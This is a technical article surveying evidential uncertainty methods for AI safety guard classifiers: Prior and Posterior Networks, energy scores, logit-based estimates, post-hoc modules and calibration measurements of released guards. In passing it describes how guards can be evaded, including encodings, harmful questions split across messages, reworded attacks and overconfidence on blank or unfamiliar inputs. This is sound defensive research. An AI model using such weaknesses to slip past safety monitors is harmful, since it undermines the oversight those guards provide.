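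The targets in these steps come from *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019). Malinin and Gales's 2018 version instead fixed the total concentration, at 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for two sets of digit images, and moved a little of the probability from the labelled class to the others. The all-corner targets of Nandy and colleagues are a variant of the third step.

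The 2019 paper's main change is to reverse the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The forward version, used in 2018, averages the log ratio of target to model over points drawn from the target, so it is large when the target has weight where the model has almost none. The reverse version averages the log ratio of model to target over points drawn from the model.

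The order makes little difference for a prompt that always gets the same label, but it matters a lot for the painkiller question, where half of the copies have the target (100, 1) and half have (1, 100). Training with the forward divergence fits one Dirichlet distribution to a mixture with a peak at each end of the line. The best fit has to cover both peaks, and is about (0.21, 0.21). Its mutual information is 0.46, more than twice the 0.193 of the flat target for OOD inputs, so a detector would rank a familiar borderline prompt as less familiar than an OOD prompt whose output matches its target exactly. Under the reverse divergence, the best output is the average of the two targets, (50.5, 50.5), which gives the narrow hump that an operator would want.

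Malinin and Gales saw this pattern when they trained small networks on three overlapping artificial classes. With the forward divergence, mutual information was higher along class boundaries than outside the data, but with the reverse divergence, it was low throughout the data and high outside it.

The forward version also hurt accuracy on photographs. Its CIFAR-10 error rate was 14.7%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 7.5% for the reverse version. In 2018, Malinin and Gales had kept the error at 8.5% by adding ordinary cross-entropy to the loss. The table gives AUROC with mutual information as the score. Each Prior Network figure averages five training runs, and the ensemble has five networks.

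| Familiar data | OOD training data | OOD test data | Ensemble | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.789 | not given | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN (scenes) | 0.856 | not given | 1.000 |
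| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | not given | 0.578 |

The last row is the most instructive for a guard developer because it tests near-OOD inputs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs of different objects. The Prior Network did little better than guessing and clearly worse than an ensemble that had seen no OOD data. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier and the choice of OOD training images, not the loss. If they are right, the method's success depends on which OOD images the developer trains on, and there is no formula for choosing them.

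### An OOD set for a guard model

These experiments all used images or artificial data, so they don't provide an OOD set for text. Inputs far from the safety data would be easy to collect, such as languages it does not cover, Base64 and other encodings, garbled text and program code. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that the set would also need inputs closer to the safety data, such as English requests with recent slang, new drug names, unusual role-play settings or harmful questions split across several messages.

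Each kind of unfamiliar text should appear in the same styles as real traffic. If all the Amharic examples came from an encyclopedia, the network could learn to flatten its output for encyclopedic prose and remain confident about an Amharic chat message. For the same reason, the unfamiliar set should include both harmful and harmless requests. It should also exclude text that the safety data already covers. Under the reverse divergence, a kind of unsafe prompt that appeared equally often in both sets, with equal weight, would be trained toward (50.5, 1), the average of (100, 1) and (1, 1), and would still look familiar.

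A developer who has collected such examples could instead label them and add them to the ordinary training data, which would fix the gap rather than only flag it. Flat targets make most sense where text is easy to collect but reviewers are hard to find, as may be the case for Amharic. But a multilingual language model may already classify many Amharic requests correctly without Amharic safety data, and a flat target would train it to output 0.5 for them instead.

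For reworded attacks, a classifier can instead be trained to keep the correct verdict but give it low concentration. Malinin and Gales did this with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier fail. With β at 1, the equivalent target for a disguised unsafe prompt is (2, 1), which still leans towards "unsafe". They then tested attacks designed with full knowledge of the network, which tried both to change its prediction and to evade detection. On CIFAR-10, a combined measure of the attacker's success was 0.25 after 1,000 steps, but it reached its maximum of 0.5 for the other defenses. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller. The attacks changed pixels by small amounts, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who rewrite sentences.

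### Evidence limited by density

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, reject training on OOD data. They argue that developers rarely have such data, and that no finite set can represent everything outside the training distribution. They also object that nothing limits the total evidence a Prior Network assigns across all possible inputs, so it can be arbitrarily confident about OOD inputs it was not trained on.

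Their alternative changes the network itself:

1. An encoder turns the input into a short list of numbers, its features z.
2. For each class k, a separate component estimates the density p(z | k), which is high where training examples of that class are common and low where they are rare.
3. The concentration is α_k = 1 + N_k × p(z | k), where N_k is the number of training examples of class k.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the densities together.

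The density components are normalizing flows, which fit a distribution by bending a simple bell-shaped one through a series of reversible steps. Suppose a guard has 6,000 unsafe and 4,000 safe training prompts:

| Prompt | Density, unsafe | Density, safe | Concentrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller question | 0.008 | 0.012 | (49, 49) |
| Clearly safe question | 0.00001 | 0.025 | (1.06, 101) |
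| Amharic recipe request | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | (1.06, 1.04) |

The made-up densities show how the method should work. Any density must integrate to 1 over the whole feature space, so raising it around the training examples lowers it elsewhere. The total evidence for the unsafe class is therefore fixed at 6,000, and training can only change how it is distributed. This constraint favors uncertainty far from the data, and the loss of Sensoy and colleagues has no equivalent.

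Strictly, N_k × p(z | k) is a count per unit of volume rather than a count of similar examples, so it changes with the scale of the features. If there are ten features, doubling all of them would divide the density by 1,024. Charpentier and colleagues added a normalization step after the encoder to keep the scale steady, which also made training more stable.

The training loss is the average cross-entropy over the predictions that the Dirichlet allows, minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet's differential entropy:

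ψ(S) − ψ(α_label) − λ × differential entropy

The entropy term favors wide distributions and gives the loss a minimum. With two classes and no evidence for the wrong one, the loss is lowest when the labelled class has a concentration of 1 + 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the entropy term. A λ of 1 gives concentrations of (2, 1), the same as updating a flat prior with one real label. Charpentier and colleagues used a λ of 0.00001, which puts the minimum at 100,001, too high to limit the concentration much in practice. They found that results depended little on this setting.

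A simpler version followed in Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*. It uses a single density for all classes to set the amount of evidence, and an ordinary softmax-style output to divide it between them. With two classes this saves only one flow, but the saving grows with the number of harm categories. The size of the training set no longer has to fix the total evidence. Ulmer and colleagues give the recommended budget for H features as

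ln N_H = ½ (H ln 2π + ln(H + 1))

For 16 features that is about 10 million, regardless of how many prompts the developer has labelled.

The 2021 paper also proves that, under mild conditions, evidence tends to zero as an input moves infinitely far from the origin in almost any direction. The proof covers encoders built from ReLU layers, which are linear within each of a finite number of regions. The theorem gives no guarantee for a guard model, because language models also contain attention and normalization layers, which do not have this form, and because a user who chooses tokens from a fixed vocabulary cannot move an input infinitely far away.

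### Results without OOD training data

The Posterior Network experiments measure the area under the precision–recall curve, with familiar inputs as the positive class. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives the share of familiar inputs in the test set, not 0.5. In the table below, the familiar data is MNIST, the score is S, and the "raw" test images have pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of the usual 0 to 1.

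| OOD test data | Prior Network trained with noise | Prior Network trained with clothing images | Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 0.538 | 0.781 | 0.946 |
| Clothing images | 0.722 | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Raw Japanese characters | 0.089 | 0.091 | 1.000 |
| Raw clothing images | 0.090 | 0.875 | 1.000 |

Charpentier and colleagues chose random noise as the Prior Network's OOD training data because using the test data would have been unfair. Noise is a weak choice, so the results in that column are worse than a careful developer could achieve. The clothing column is more informative. The network perfectly detected the kind of OOD image it had trained on but did worse on other kinds.

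The 2021 comparison shows the same thing on CIFAR-10. A Prior Network that had seen house numbers in training scored 0.999 on house numbers but only 0.596 on photographs of celebrities. On the same two sets, the Posterior Network scored 0.792 and 0.758, and the Natural Posterior Network scored 0.778 and 0.769. An ensemble of ordinary networks matched these density methods, scoring 0.825 and 0.742, but needed several runs per image.

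In several of these tests, S was no better than the plain class probabilities. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, the Natural Posterior Network scored 0.823 with the entropy of its mean prediction and 0.778 with its evidence. The mean prediction returns to an even split when the evidence disappears, so the class probabilities already contain much of the information.

A guard developer would probably prefer to leave an existing encoder alone and fit only the densities. Charpentier and colleagues tried this on sensor readings from electric motors, with two of the eleven classes left out of training to serve as OOD data:

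| Version | Accuracy | OOD detection using S |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and densities trained together | 98.0% | 0.887 |
| Densities added to a trained encoder | 98.4% | 0.718 |
| The same, without the normalization step | 15.1% | 0.567 |
| No densities | 55.4% | 0.312 |

Adding densities afterwards kept the accuracy but lost much of the detection performance. Removing the densities hurt performance most, which supports the claim that they are responsible for the method's results.

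The weak point is the encoder. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects only changes in features relevant to the task, so a network that classifies shapes will probably miss a change of color. Ulmer and colleagues describe a related problem called feature collapse, in which a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features because the differences between them did not help in training. Safety classification seems especially prone to this. A guard can learn to recognize "safe" largely by the absence of signs of harm, and it may detect no such signs in a language it has not learned to classify. The encoder could then place the Amharic request among the ordinary safe prompts, where the density is high. Newer density methods try to address this weakness.

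### Choosing a route

The loss function from Sensoy and colleagues is the easiest to try. A Prior Network suits an operator who already knows which kinds of input the guard should not judge; otherwise, a Posterior Network is a better fit.

| | Sensoy loss | Prior Network (reverse KL) | Posterior or Natural Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD data needed | None | Yes, without labels | None |
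| Retraining cost | Fine-tuning with a new output layer | Fine-tuning on familiar and OOD examples | Fine-tuning with added densities; cheaper but weaker if the encoder stays fixed |
| Hyperparameters | Evidence function; weight and schedule of the penalty | β; weight and make-up of the OOD set | Number of features; type of flow; entropy weight; evidence budget (Natural version) |
| Typical failure | High S on OOD inputs, low S on borderline familiar ones | High S on inputs unlike the OOD training set | High S when unfamiliar inputs have familiar features |

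## Reading concentrations from a classifier that is already trained

If an operator cannot retrain a finished guard model, the simplest way to get a Dirichlet distribution is to convert the model's logits into concentrations, since a large logit looks like strong evidence. The conversion takes one line of code, but ordinary training does not determine the resulting total concentration S.

### Identical probabilities, different totals

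The obvious way to convert logits to concentrations is to set α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit for class k. The mean of the Dirichlet distribution is α_k / S, where S is the sum of the concentrations, so it equals the softmax of the logits. As Malinin and Gales pointed out, this makes any softmax classifier a predictor of a Dirichlet mean. The conversion leaves the guard's scores unchanged, and S seems to be available without further training.

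The method is flawed because adding a constant c to every logit changes S but not the mean. It multiplies each concentration, and therefore S, by exp(c), and this factor cancels in the mean. With the unsafe class first, logits of (3, −3) give a p(unsafe) of 0.9975 and an S of about 20. Adding 5 to both gives (8, 2), which has the same probability and cross-entropy loss but an S of about 2,988. Malinin and Gales call S the precision and describe it as "degenerate under standard cross-entropy training".

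Because c can differ from one input to the next, two guards could give the same probability for every possible prompt and still rank the prompts by S in opposite orders. If c were the same for every input, the threshold would move, but the ranking of inputs by S, and therefore the AUROC, would not change.

Training with cross-entropy does not correct a common shift in the logits. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, and these differences add up to zero over the classes. Kim (2026) notes in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* that the loss of a language model is therefore flat in the direction of a common shift, so a developer who watches only the loss cannot see the logits drift. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidential Transformation Network* that if a network can fit its training data perfectly, the loss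 can approach zero whether S stays finite or grows without limit. For an unsafe prompt, logits of (3, −30) and (33, 0) both give almost no loss, but S is about 20 for the first and about 2 × 10^14 for the second.

### Exponential, ReLU and softplus

Other conversions apply ReLU or softplus to the logits and add 1, as in standard evidential learning. The table compares them on three pairs of logits that differ only by a constant added to both logits. Each cell gives the mean probability of "unsafe", then K/S.

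| Logits (unsafe, safe) | exp(z) | 1 + max(z, 0) | 1 + softplus(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0.9975; 0.0007 | 0.75; 0.17 | 0.74; 0.16 |
| (3, −3) | 0.9975; 0.10 | 0.80; 0.40 | 0.79; 0.39 |
| (−2, −8) | 0.9975; 14.7 | 0.50; 1.00 | 0.53; 0.94 |

Converting the logits with ReLU or softplus changes the prediction as well as the uncertainty. An operator who blocks prompts scoring above 0.78 would block the second prompt but not the first, although the original guard gave them the same score. In the last row, both logits are negative, so ReLU turns a near-certain prediction into the flat distribution.

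These functions work in the method of Sensoy and colleagues because the network trains through them and learns logits that suit them, but a guard that is already trained has learned logits that suit softmax. Of these functions, only the exponential preserves the guard's predictions, but it also turns modest differences in logits into enormous differences in S. A logit of 30 becomes a concentration of about 10^13. Chun and colleagues wanted to train further on the converted values and rejected the exponential because such large numbers can overflow and destabilize the gradients.

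### The energy score

A widely used detector for OOD inputs relies on the same quantity under another name. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T × log Σ exp(z_k / T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1. At that setting the sum is S under the exponential conversion, so the energy is −log S. High energy means low total concentration, and a threshold on one is a threshold on the other. The energies for (8, 2) and (3, −3) are −8.0 and −3.0.

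Liu, Owens and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this approach with two images and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The highest class probability was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a house number, so it barely distinguished them. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which correspond to S values of about 72,000 and 1,200.

With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector using the highest class probability also accepted an average of 51.0% of OOD images across six sets, compared with 33.0% for the one using energy. The gain in AUROC was much smaller, from 0.909 to 0.919, and energy scored lower on two of the six sets, textures (0.852 against 0.885) and house numbers (0.910 against 0.919).

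They also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so high energy indicates a rare input. This requires assuming that the density is proportional to S. Two classifiers with identical predictions can have different values of S everywhere, in which case they would imply different densities for the same data.

A second version of the method fine-tunes the classifier with a penalty on familiar images whose energy is too high and on OOD training images whose energy is too low. With this change, the share of OOD images accepted fell to 3.3%. Here S reflects familiarity because the classifier is trained to make it do so, as in Prior Networks. Evidential training can also be seen as a kind of energy-based training.

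### What the size of the logits contains

Energy did help on photographs without any such penalty, so the logits of a finished classifier must contain something useful. With two classes it is easy to separate what S adds to the probability:

log S = (z_unsafe + z_safe) / 2 + log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2))

where d is the difference between the logits. The second term depends only on d, and so does the guard's probability. Any new information has to come from the first term, the average logit. For (8, 2) the two terms are 5 and 3.0, and for (3, −3) they are 0 and 3.0.

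Liu, Owens and colleagues explain their results by showing that training lowers the energy of the correct label and raises that of the others, with a net fall in energy for the training data. With two classes, a gradient step on the logits raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Going from (0, 0) to (3, −3) raises S, the sum of the exponentiated logits, from 2 to about 20, but the average logit is still 0, so the probability already captures the whole change. With ten classes, the differences between logits contain information that the highest probability leaves out, so energy can beat that baseline even if the average logit is worthless. Energy lacks this advantage in a safe/unsafe guard, where the only difference between logits is the one that determines the probability.

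The average logit can still vary between inputs, because each logit is a weighted sum of features from the network's last hidden layer. Features that respond to patterns in the training data may respond weakly to an unfamiliar input, which would make all the logits smaller. This is plausible for image classifiers, but language models normalize the final hidden state before they compute logits (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). The normalization largely removes differences in overall size, so an unfamiliar input can lower the logits only by changing the pattern of features.

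A guard with a newly added two-output layer is a particularly poor candidate for this method. For every training example, the gradients for the two sets of output weights are equal and opposite, so the sum of the two sets keeps its random starting value unless weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, shrinks it. The average logit is therefore a random weighting of the features, and there is no reason to expect it to be lower for Amharic than for English.

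A guard that answers in text takes its two logits from a large vocabulary, which gives a different breakdown:

log S = log Z + log(p_unsafe + p_safe)

Z is the softmax denominator over the whole vocabulary, and the two probabilities are the full softmax probabilities of the label tokens. The second term comes from the labels' total probability, which the usual two-token score discards. Adding a constant to every logit in the vocabulary does not change this total, so an operator can use it without worrying about such shifts. But a guard fine-tuned to produce only labels may give them nearly all the probability on unfamiliar text too.

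The first term, log Z, depends on how the developer kept training stable. According to *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), output logits can become very negative late in training if there is no weight decay. One remedy is the z-loss, a small penalty that grows as log Z moves away from zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)² for the OLMo 2 language models. If log Z were exactly zero, Z would be 1 and S would equal the total probability of the two labels. S could then never exceed 1, so K/S would be at least 2 even for the most confident verdict.

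ReLU works less well on such a model. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that many sets of logits give a Z of 1. All tokens can have the same negative logit, or one can have a logit near 0 while the rest have very negative ones. The first set gives every token the same probability, while the second gives one token nearly all of it. Neither set has a positive logit, so ReLU gives zero evidence for both.

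Even where S tracks familiarity, its baseline may differ between classes. *TriScore* (2026) reports that some classes get larger logits across all familiar data, and subtracts each class's average familiar logit before computing the energy. Suppose a guard's average logits are 1 for "unsafe" and 5 for "safe". An unsafe prompt with logits (6, 4) and a safe one with logits (0, 10) each have a logit 5 above average for their own class and 1 below average for the other. Raw S is 458 for the first and 22,027 for the second, so the detector would treat unsafe prompts as unfamiliar. After the subtraction, S is 149 for both. The correction takes little compute and is worth making on a guard, but it uses the same averages for every input, so it cannot remove a shift that varies between inputs.

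CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, is a rare case where the scale is better defined. Its logits come from cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. Training also compares different images for the same caption, so a shift that affected only one image would change the loss. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) convert these similarities to concentrations with α_k = exp((similarity + 1) / 0.07), which keeps each one at 1 or above. But they found that images altered to fool CLIP often had lower uncertainty than the originals, and they had to fine-tune the model to correct this. A fixed scale evidently does not protect a detector from deliberate attempts to mislead the classifier.

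### Token logits as evidence

The best-known attempt to read evidence from a language model's raw logits is LogTokU, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*. It addresses a problem with free text, where several next tokens can be right. When they asked Llama 2 to name a president, the most likely first token of the name had a probability of only 0.377. The model knew many presidents, so the low probability did not mean ignorance. LogTokU has four steps:

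1. At each token of the answer, take the K largest logits in the vocabulary and use them directly as concentrations.
2. Compute aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the predictions that this Dirichlet distribution allows.
3. Compute epistemic uncertainty as K / Σ (α_k + 1).
4. Multiply the two, take the inverse as the token's reliability, and average over the least reliable tokens to score the whole answer.

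The third step applies the vacuity formula with the logits as evidence, although the second step treats them as concentrations. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, low epistemic uncertainty should mean that the model has strong evidence for several good continuations, and high epistemic uncertainty should mean that it has little evidence for any. In a guard model, the painkiller question would ideally produce two large label logits and the Amharic recipe request two small ones.

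On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LogTokU separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.697 to 0.798 across six Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The AUROC for token entropy was 0.640 to 0.725. LogTokU scored higher on every model, by 0.024 to 0.075.

Their other experiment isolates the epistemic part. Models labelled the emotions in tweets, many of which had more than one correct label, and gave a second label only when epistemic uncertainty was low. A correct second label earned a point, and a wrong one could lose a point. The normalized score for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 86.2%, compared with 74.9% when the decision was based on entropy. For the smallest Llama 3 model, the scores were 83.9% and 82.3%. These results are evidence that the size of the logits in these models indicated whether an answer was correct, but the experiment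 didn't test whether it indicated how familiar an input was.

Ma, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding the same constant to every logit changes their uncertainty estimate but not the probabilities. Logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but their formula gives epistemic uncertainties of 0.050 and 0.033. They reply that gradient descent still constrains the logits, and they rewrite cross-entropy as an evidential loss plus a term that limits the logits' size. But the rewriting adds and subtracts the same quantities, so the total loss still does not change when all the logits shift equally. Any constraint has to come from something other than cross-entropy, such as weight decay, the starting weights or a z-loss, and these differ between models. If a model met the z-loss target exactly and negative logits were set to zero, epistemic uncertainty would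 be 1 for every token.

Results from other language models are encouraging but inconclusive. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and scored each group by the average negative logit of its tokens. On Qwen3-8B and a Baidu model, this score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.748 to 0.810, compared with 0.696 to 0.774 for semantic entropy, which measures how far the sampled answers disagree in meaning. When all the samples agreed, semantic entropy was zero and could not rank the questions, while the logit score still reached 0.589 to 0.667. But the comparison leaves out ordinary token probabilities, which also vary in such cases, so it cannot show whether the gain came from the raw size of the logits.

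*UT-ACA* (2026) reports weaker results for two logit-based scores at spotting tokens that Llama-3.1-8B should be unsure of. The spread of the ten largest logits caught 36% of those tokens, and the gap between the top two had a mean accuracy close to chance. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither score, so the experiment provides little evidence about S. A small evidential classifier, trained on labelled tokens with access to the model's hidden states, caught 74%, which is a more useful result for a guard developer.

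### A proxy for a closed model

Operators who use a commercial model through an interface may see no logits at all. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, adapt LogTokU for this situation with a small open model as a proxy:

1. Send about 100 prompts to the closed model and keep ten typical answers to each.
2. Fine-tune the proxy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to reproduce these answers. A second small network tries to tell the proxy's answers from the real ones, and the proxy also trains to defeat it.
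3. For a new answer from the closed model, run the proxy over the text and record its logits at each token.
4. Apply ReLU to the largest logits and compute the two LogTokU uncertainties.

With GPT-4 as the closed model, the AUROC for correct answers on TruthfulQA was 0.808. The best alternative method, which needed several samples from GPT-4 for each question, reached 0.661. The difference was smaller on biomedical questions, at 0.699 to 0.658.

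Most of this performance did not depend on imitating GPT-4. The same Llama model scored 0.778 without any fine-tuning. When the target was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the proxy reached 0.802, while LogTokU on the target's own logits reached 0.722. So the proxy's logits seem to measure how plausible an answer is under a competent small model, and to contain little information about gaps specific to the closed model. This may be good enough for catching wrong answers. But for a closed guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", a flag would depend mainly on which inputs are unfamiliar to the proxy. If the proxy handled Amharic well, for example, it could flag none of the Amharic inputs that are unfamiliar to the guard.

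### Evidential modules on a frozen network

If the operator has access to the guard's weights, they can train a small module with a loss that depends on S, which the guard's raw logits were not trained with. The module can also read the guard's hidden states, which Liang and colleagues rank above token probabilities in how much information they carry about a language model's uncertainty. Freezing the guard while training the module avoids the risk of damaging the guard by training it on a small dataset.

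The Evidential Transformation Network of Chun and colleagues rescales the logits by a different amount for each input:

1. A small network reads the last hidden state of the frozen model and outputs a Gamma distribution over a positive number A.
2. The module draws several values of A and computes α_k = softplus(A × z_k) + b_k for each, where the b_k are learned constants that replace the usual 1.
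3. In training, the loss penalizes the distance from a target Dirichlet with a very high concentration on the correct class, around 10,000. A second term keeps the distribution of A close to a chosen prior.
4. In use, the module averages the class probabilities over the draws. Ten draws were enough.

Because A is positive, multiplying the logits by it never changes their order, so accuracy stays the same. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.7% with the module and 84.9% when Chun and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model itself with an evidential loss.

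The OOD results on language models are less favorable to the Dirichlet distribution. Chun and colleagues took the familiar questions from RACE or OpenBookQA (elementary science) and used questions on mathematics, computer science and health as the OOD ones. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, with familiar questions as the positive class.

| Familiar questions | No module, highest probability | Module, highest probability | Module, mutual information | Module, differential entropy |
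|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.909 |

The module's best score in both rows was its ordinary highest probability. On RACE, the two scores that use the whole Dirichlet distribution did worse than the classifier without the module. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD data, the module's three scores were between 0.852 and 0.856, well above the ordinary classifier's 0.733. In these tests, the module improved the probabilities more reliably than it made S useful as a separate signal.

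This fits how the module is trained. The loss now determines S for familiar inputs, but the target is high for all of them, and no training example shows the module which inputs should get a low S. Chun and colleagues left out a term for OOD inputs because it would require extra data or a density model. Rescaling also doesn't remove a shift in the logits. Adding a constant to all the frozen model's logits would leave its predictions the same but change the module's output.

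GUIDE, from *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025), creates training examples that call for low concentration by adding noise to the original training images. Its module takes features from the hidden layers that contribute most to the frozen network's predictions, rather than the final logits, and outputs α_k = exp(·) + 1. It trains on increasingly noisy copies of each image, with the pixels that matter most to the prediction corrupted first. As the noise increases, the training target moves from the true label towards an even split, but it moves less if the frozen network is still confident in the true class. For example, with two classes, half the pixels corrupted and a confidence of 0.8 in the true class, the target is 0.83 for that class and 0.17 for the other.

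The gains were large for OOD images that look very different from the training set. The AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.949 for clothing images against handwritten digits, and from 0.820 to 0.894 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a near-OOD test, it rose only from 0.704 to 0.716. The module was also three to five points less accurate than the frozen network on CIFAR-10, so an operator would do better to keep the frozen network's predictions and use GUIDE only for uncertainty.

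Soft targets and the adapted loss were essential. Adding the noisy images to an earlier evidential module with a standard loss lowered its AUROC on the clothing test from 0.777 to 0.729.

A guard would need a textual equivalent of pixel noise, such as deleting or scrambling the words that most affect the verdict. That would teach the module about garbled text, but an Amharic request or a new drug name is not garbled. The loss would also push S down for borderline prompts, as it would for corrupted ones, because one of its terms multiplies S by the disagreement between target and prediction. For a painkiller question that reviewers label unsafe half the time, a correct prediction of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of S/4, the same as for a fully corrupted input.

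## How miscalibrated safety classifiers are, and what recalibration changes

The exponential conversion keeps a guard's probabilities, so a miscalibrated guard produces a Dirichlet distribution with a miscalibrated mean. Recalibration can reduce this error, but it cannot determine the total concentration S and can change which inputs have the lowest S.

### Measurements on current guards

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of twelve released guards on seven datasets. They also tested their own LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and checks whether a language model reconstructs them better under the label "safe" or "unsafe". The table shows seven of the thirteen guards, all of which had their lowest ECE on the responses to XSTest, a dataset whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

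| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% (OpenAI Moderation) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% (BeaverTails) |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% (PHTest) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 2.5% | 29.5% (PHTest) |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 3.5% | 30.5% (PHTest) |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% (BeaverTails) |
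| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% (OpenAI Moderation) |

The averages differ by 5 points at most, while a single guard's ECE varies by 14 to 27 points between datasets. PHTest, where three of the guards did worst, contains harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

ECE can also hide rare but extreme errors. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, but their average log losses are 1.69 and 0.50. A wrong verdict has a log loss of 2.3 at 90% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, so Llama Guard 4 probably makes some of its mistakes with near-total confidence.

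*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards on about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of six benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 15.5% in that test, compared with 9.5% in the table above. The paper also tested general-purpose language models as moderators. Of the five it ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful content.

Unfamiliar formats make calibration much worse. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested public guards on three benchmarks whose formats differ from ordinary prompts and responses, such as logs of an AI agent's actions or cases that come with a written policy. Every guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one benchmark. They then trained a small Qwen3Guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, penalizing confidence that exceeded the model's reliability across the other versions of the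 same case. Its average ECE on the three benchmarks fell by 35 points. F1, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose by 45 points, so much of the calibration gain may come from more accurate verdicts.

### Overconfident verdicts, attacks and blank inputs

Liu and colleagues examined nine guards from 2023 and 2024 on twelve datasets: seven of prompts, four of responses and one of jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. All nine guards could classify responses, and six could also classify prompts. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. On one test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the unsafe prompts on that set but flagged only 4.4% of the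 safe ones.

On the jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence cannot explain all of the ECE. That F1 means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures were measured on the same verdicts, more than 20 of the 35 points must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

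Liu and colleagues also gave the guards a prompt containing only a space. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, Llama Guard 2 gave it 98.9% and Llama Guard 3 gave it 90.5%. NVIDIA's two Aegis guards gave it 53.1% and 29.4%. When the prompt was the single word "unsafe", Llama Guard 3's probability for "safe" fell to 53.1%. "Safe" is a reasonable verdict on a blank prompt, but some guards were nearly certain of it with no content to judge. They might be just as confident about an Amharic request in which they recognize nothing.

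Some guards' ratings of a response also depend partly on its prompt. For a blank response, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues found the same weakness in newer guards by attaching identical safe responses to safe and unsafe prompts. Qwen3Guard's flag rate was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts, and Llama Guard 4's was 13 points higher. The difference was below 1 point for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses.

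### Training a guard to predict a probability

Most guards learn from labels that are either safe or unsafe, but a response that has only just begun could still become either. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, therefore trained a guard to predict how often such a response would turn out to be unsafe:

1. Give a harmful prompt to a language model and stop its response after 5 to 15 tokens.
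2. Let the model continue from that point 16 separate times.
3. Have a judge model classify the 16 full responses, and use the unsafe share as the training target.
4. Train the guard to predict this share from the prompt and from the probabilities of the language model's 50 most likely tokens at each step.

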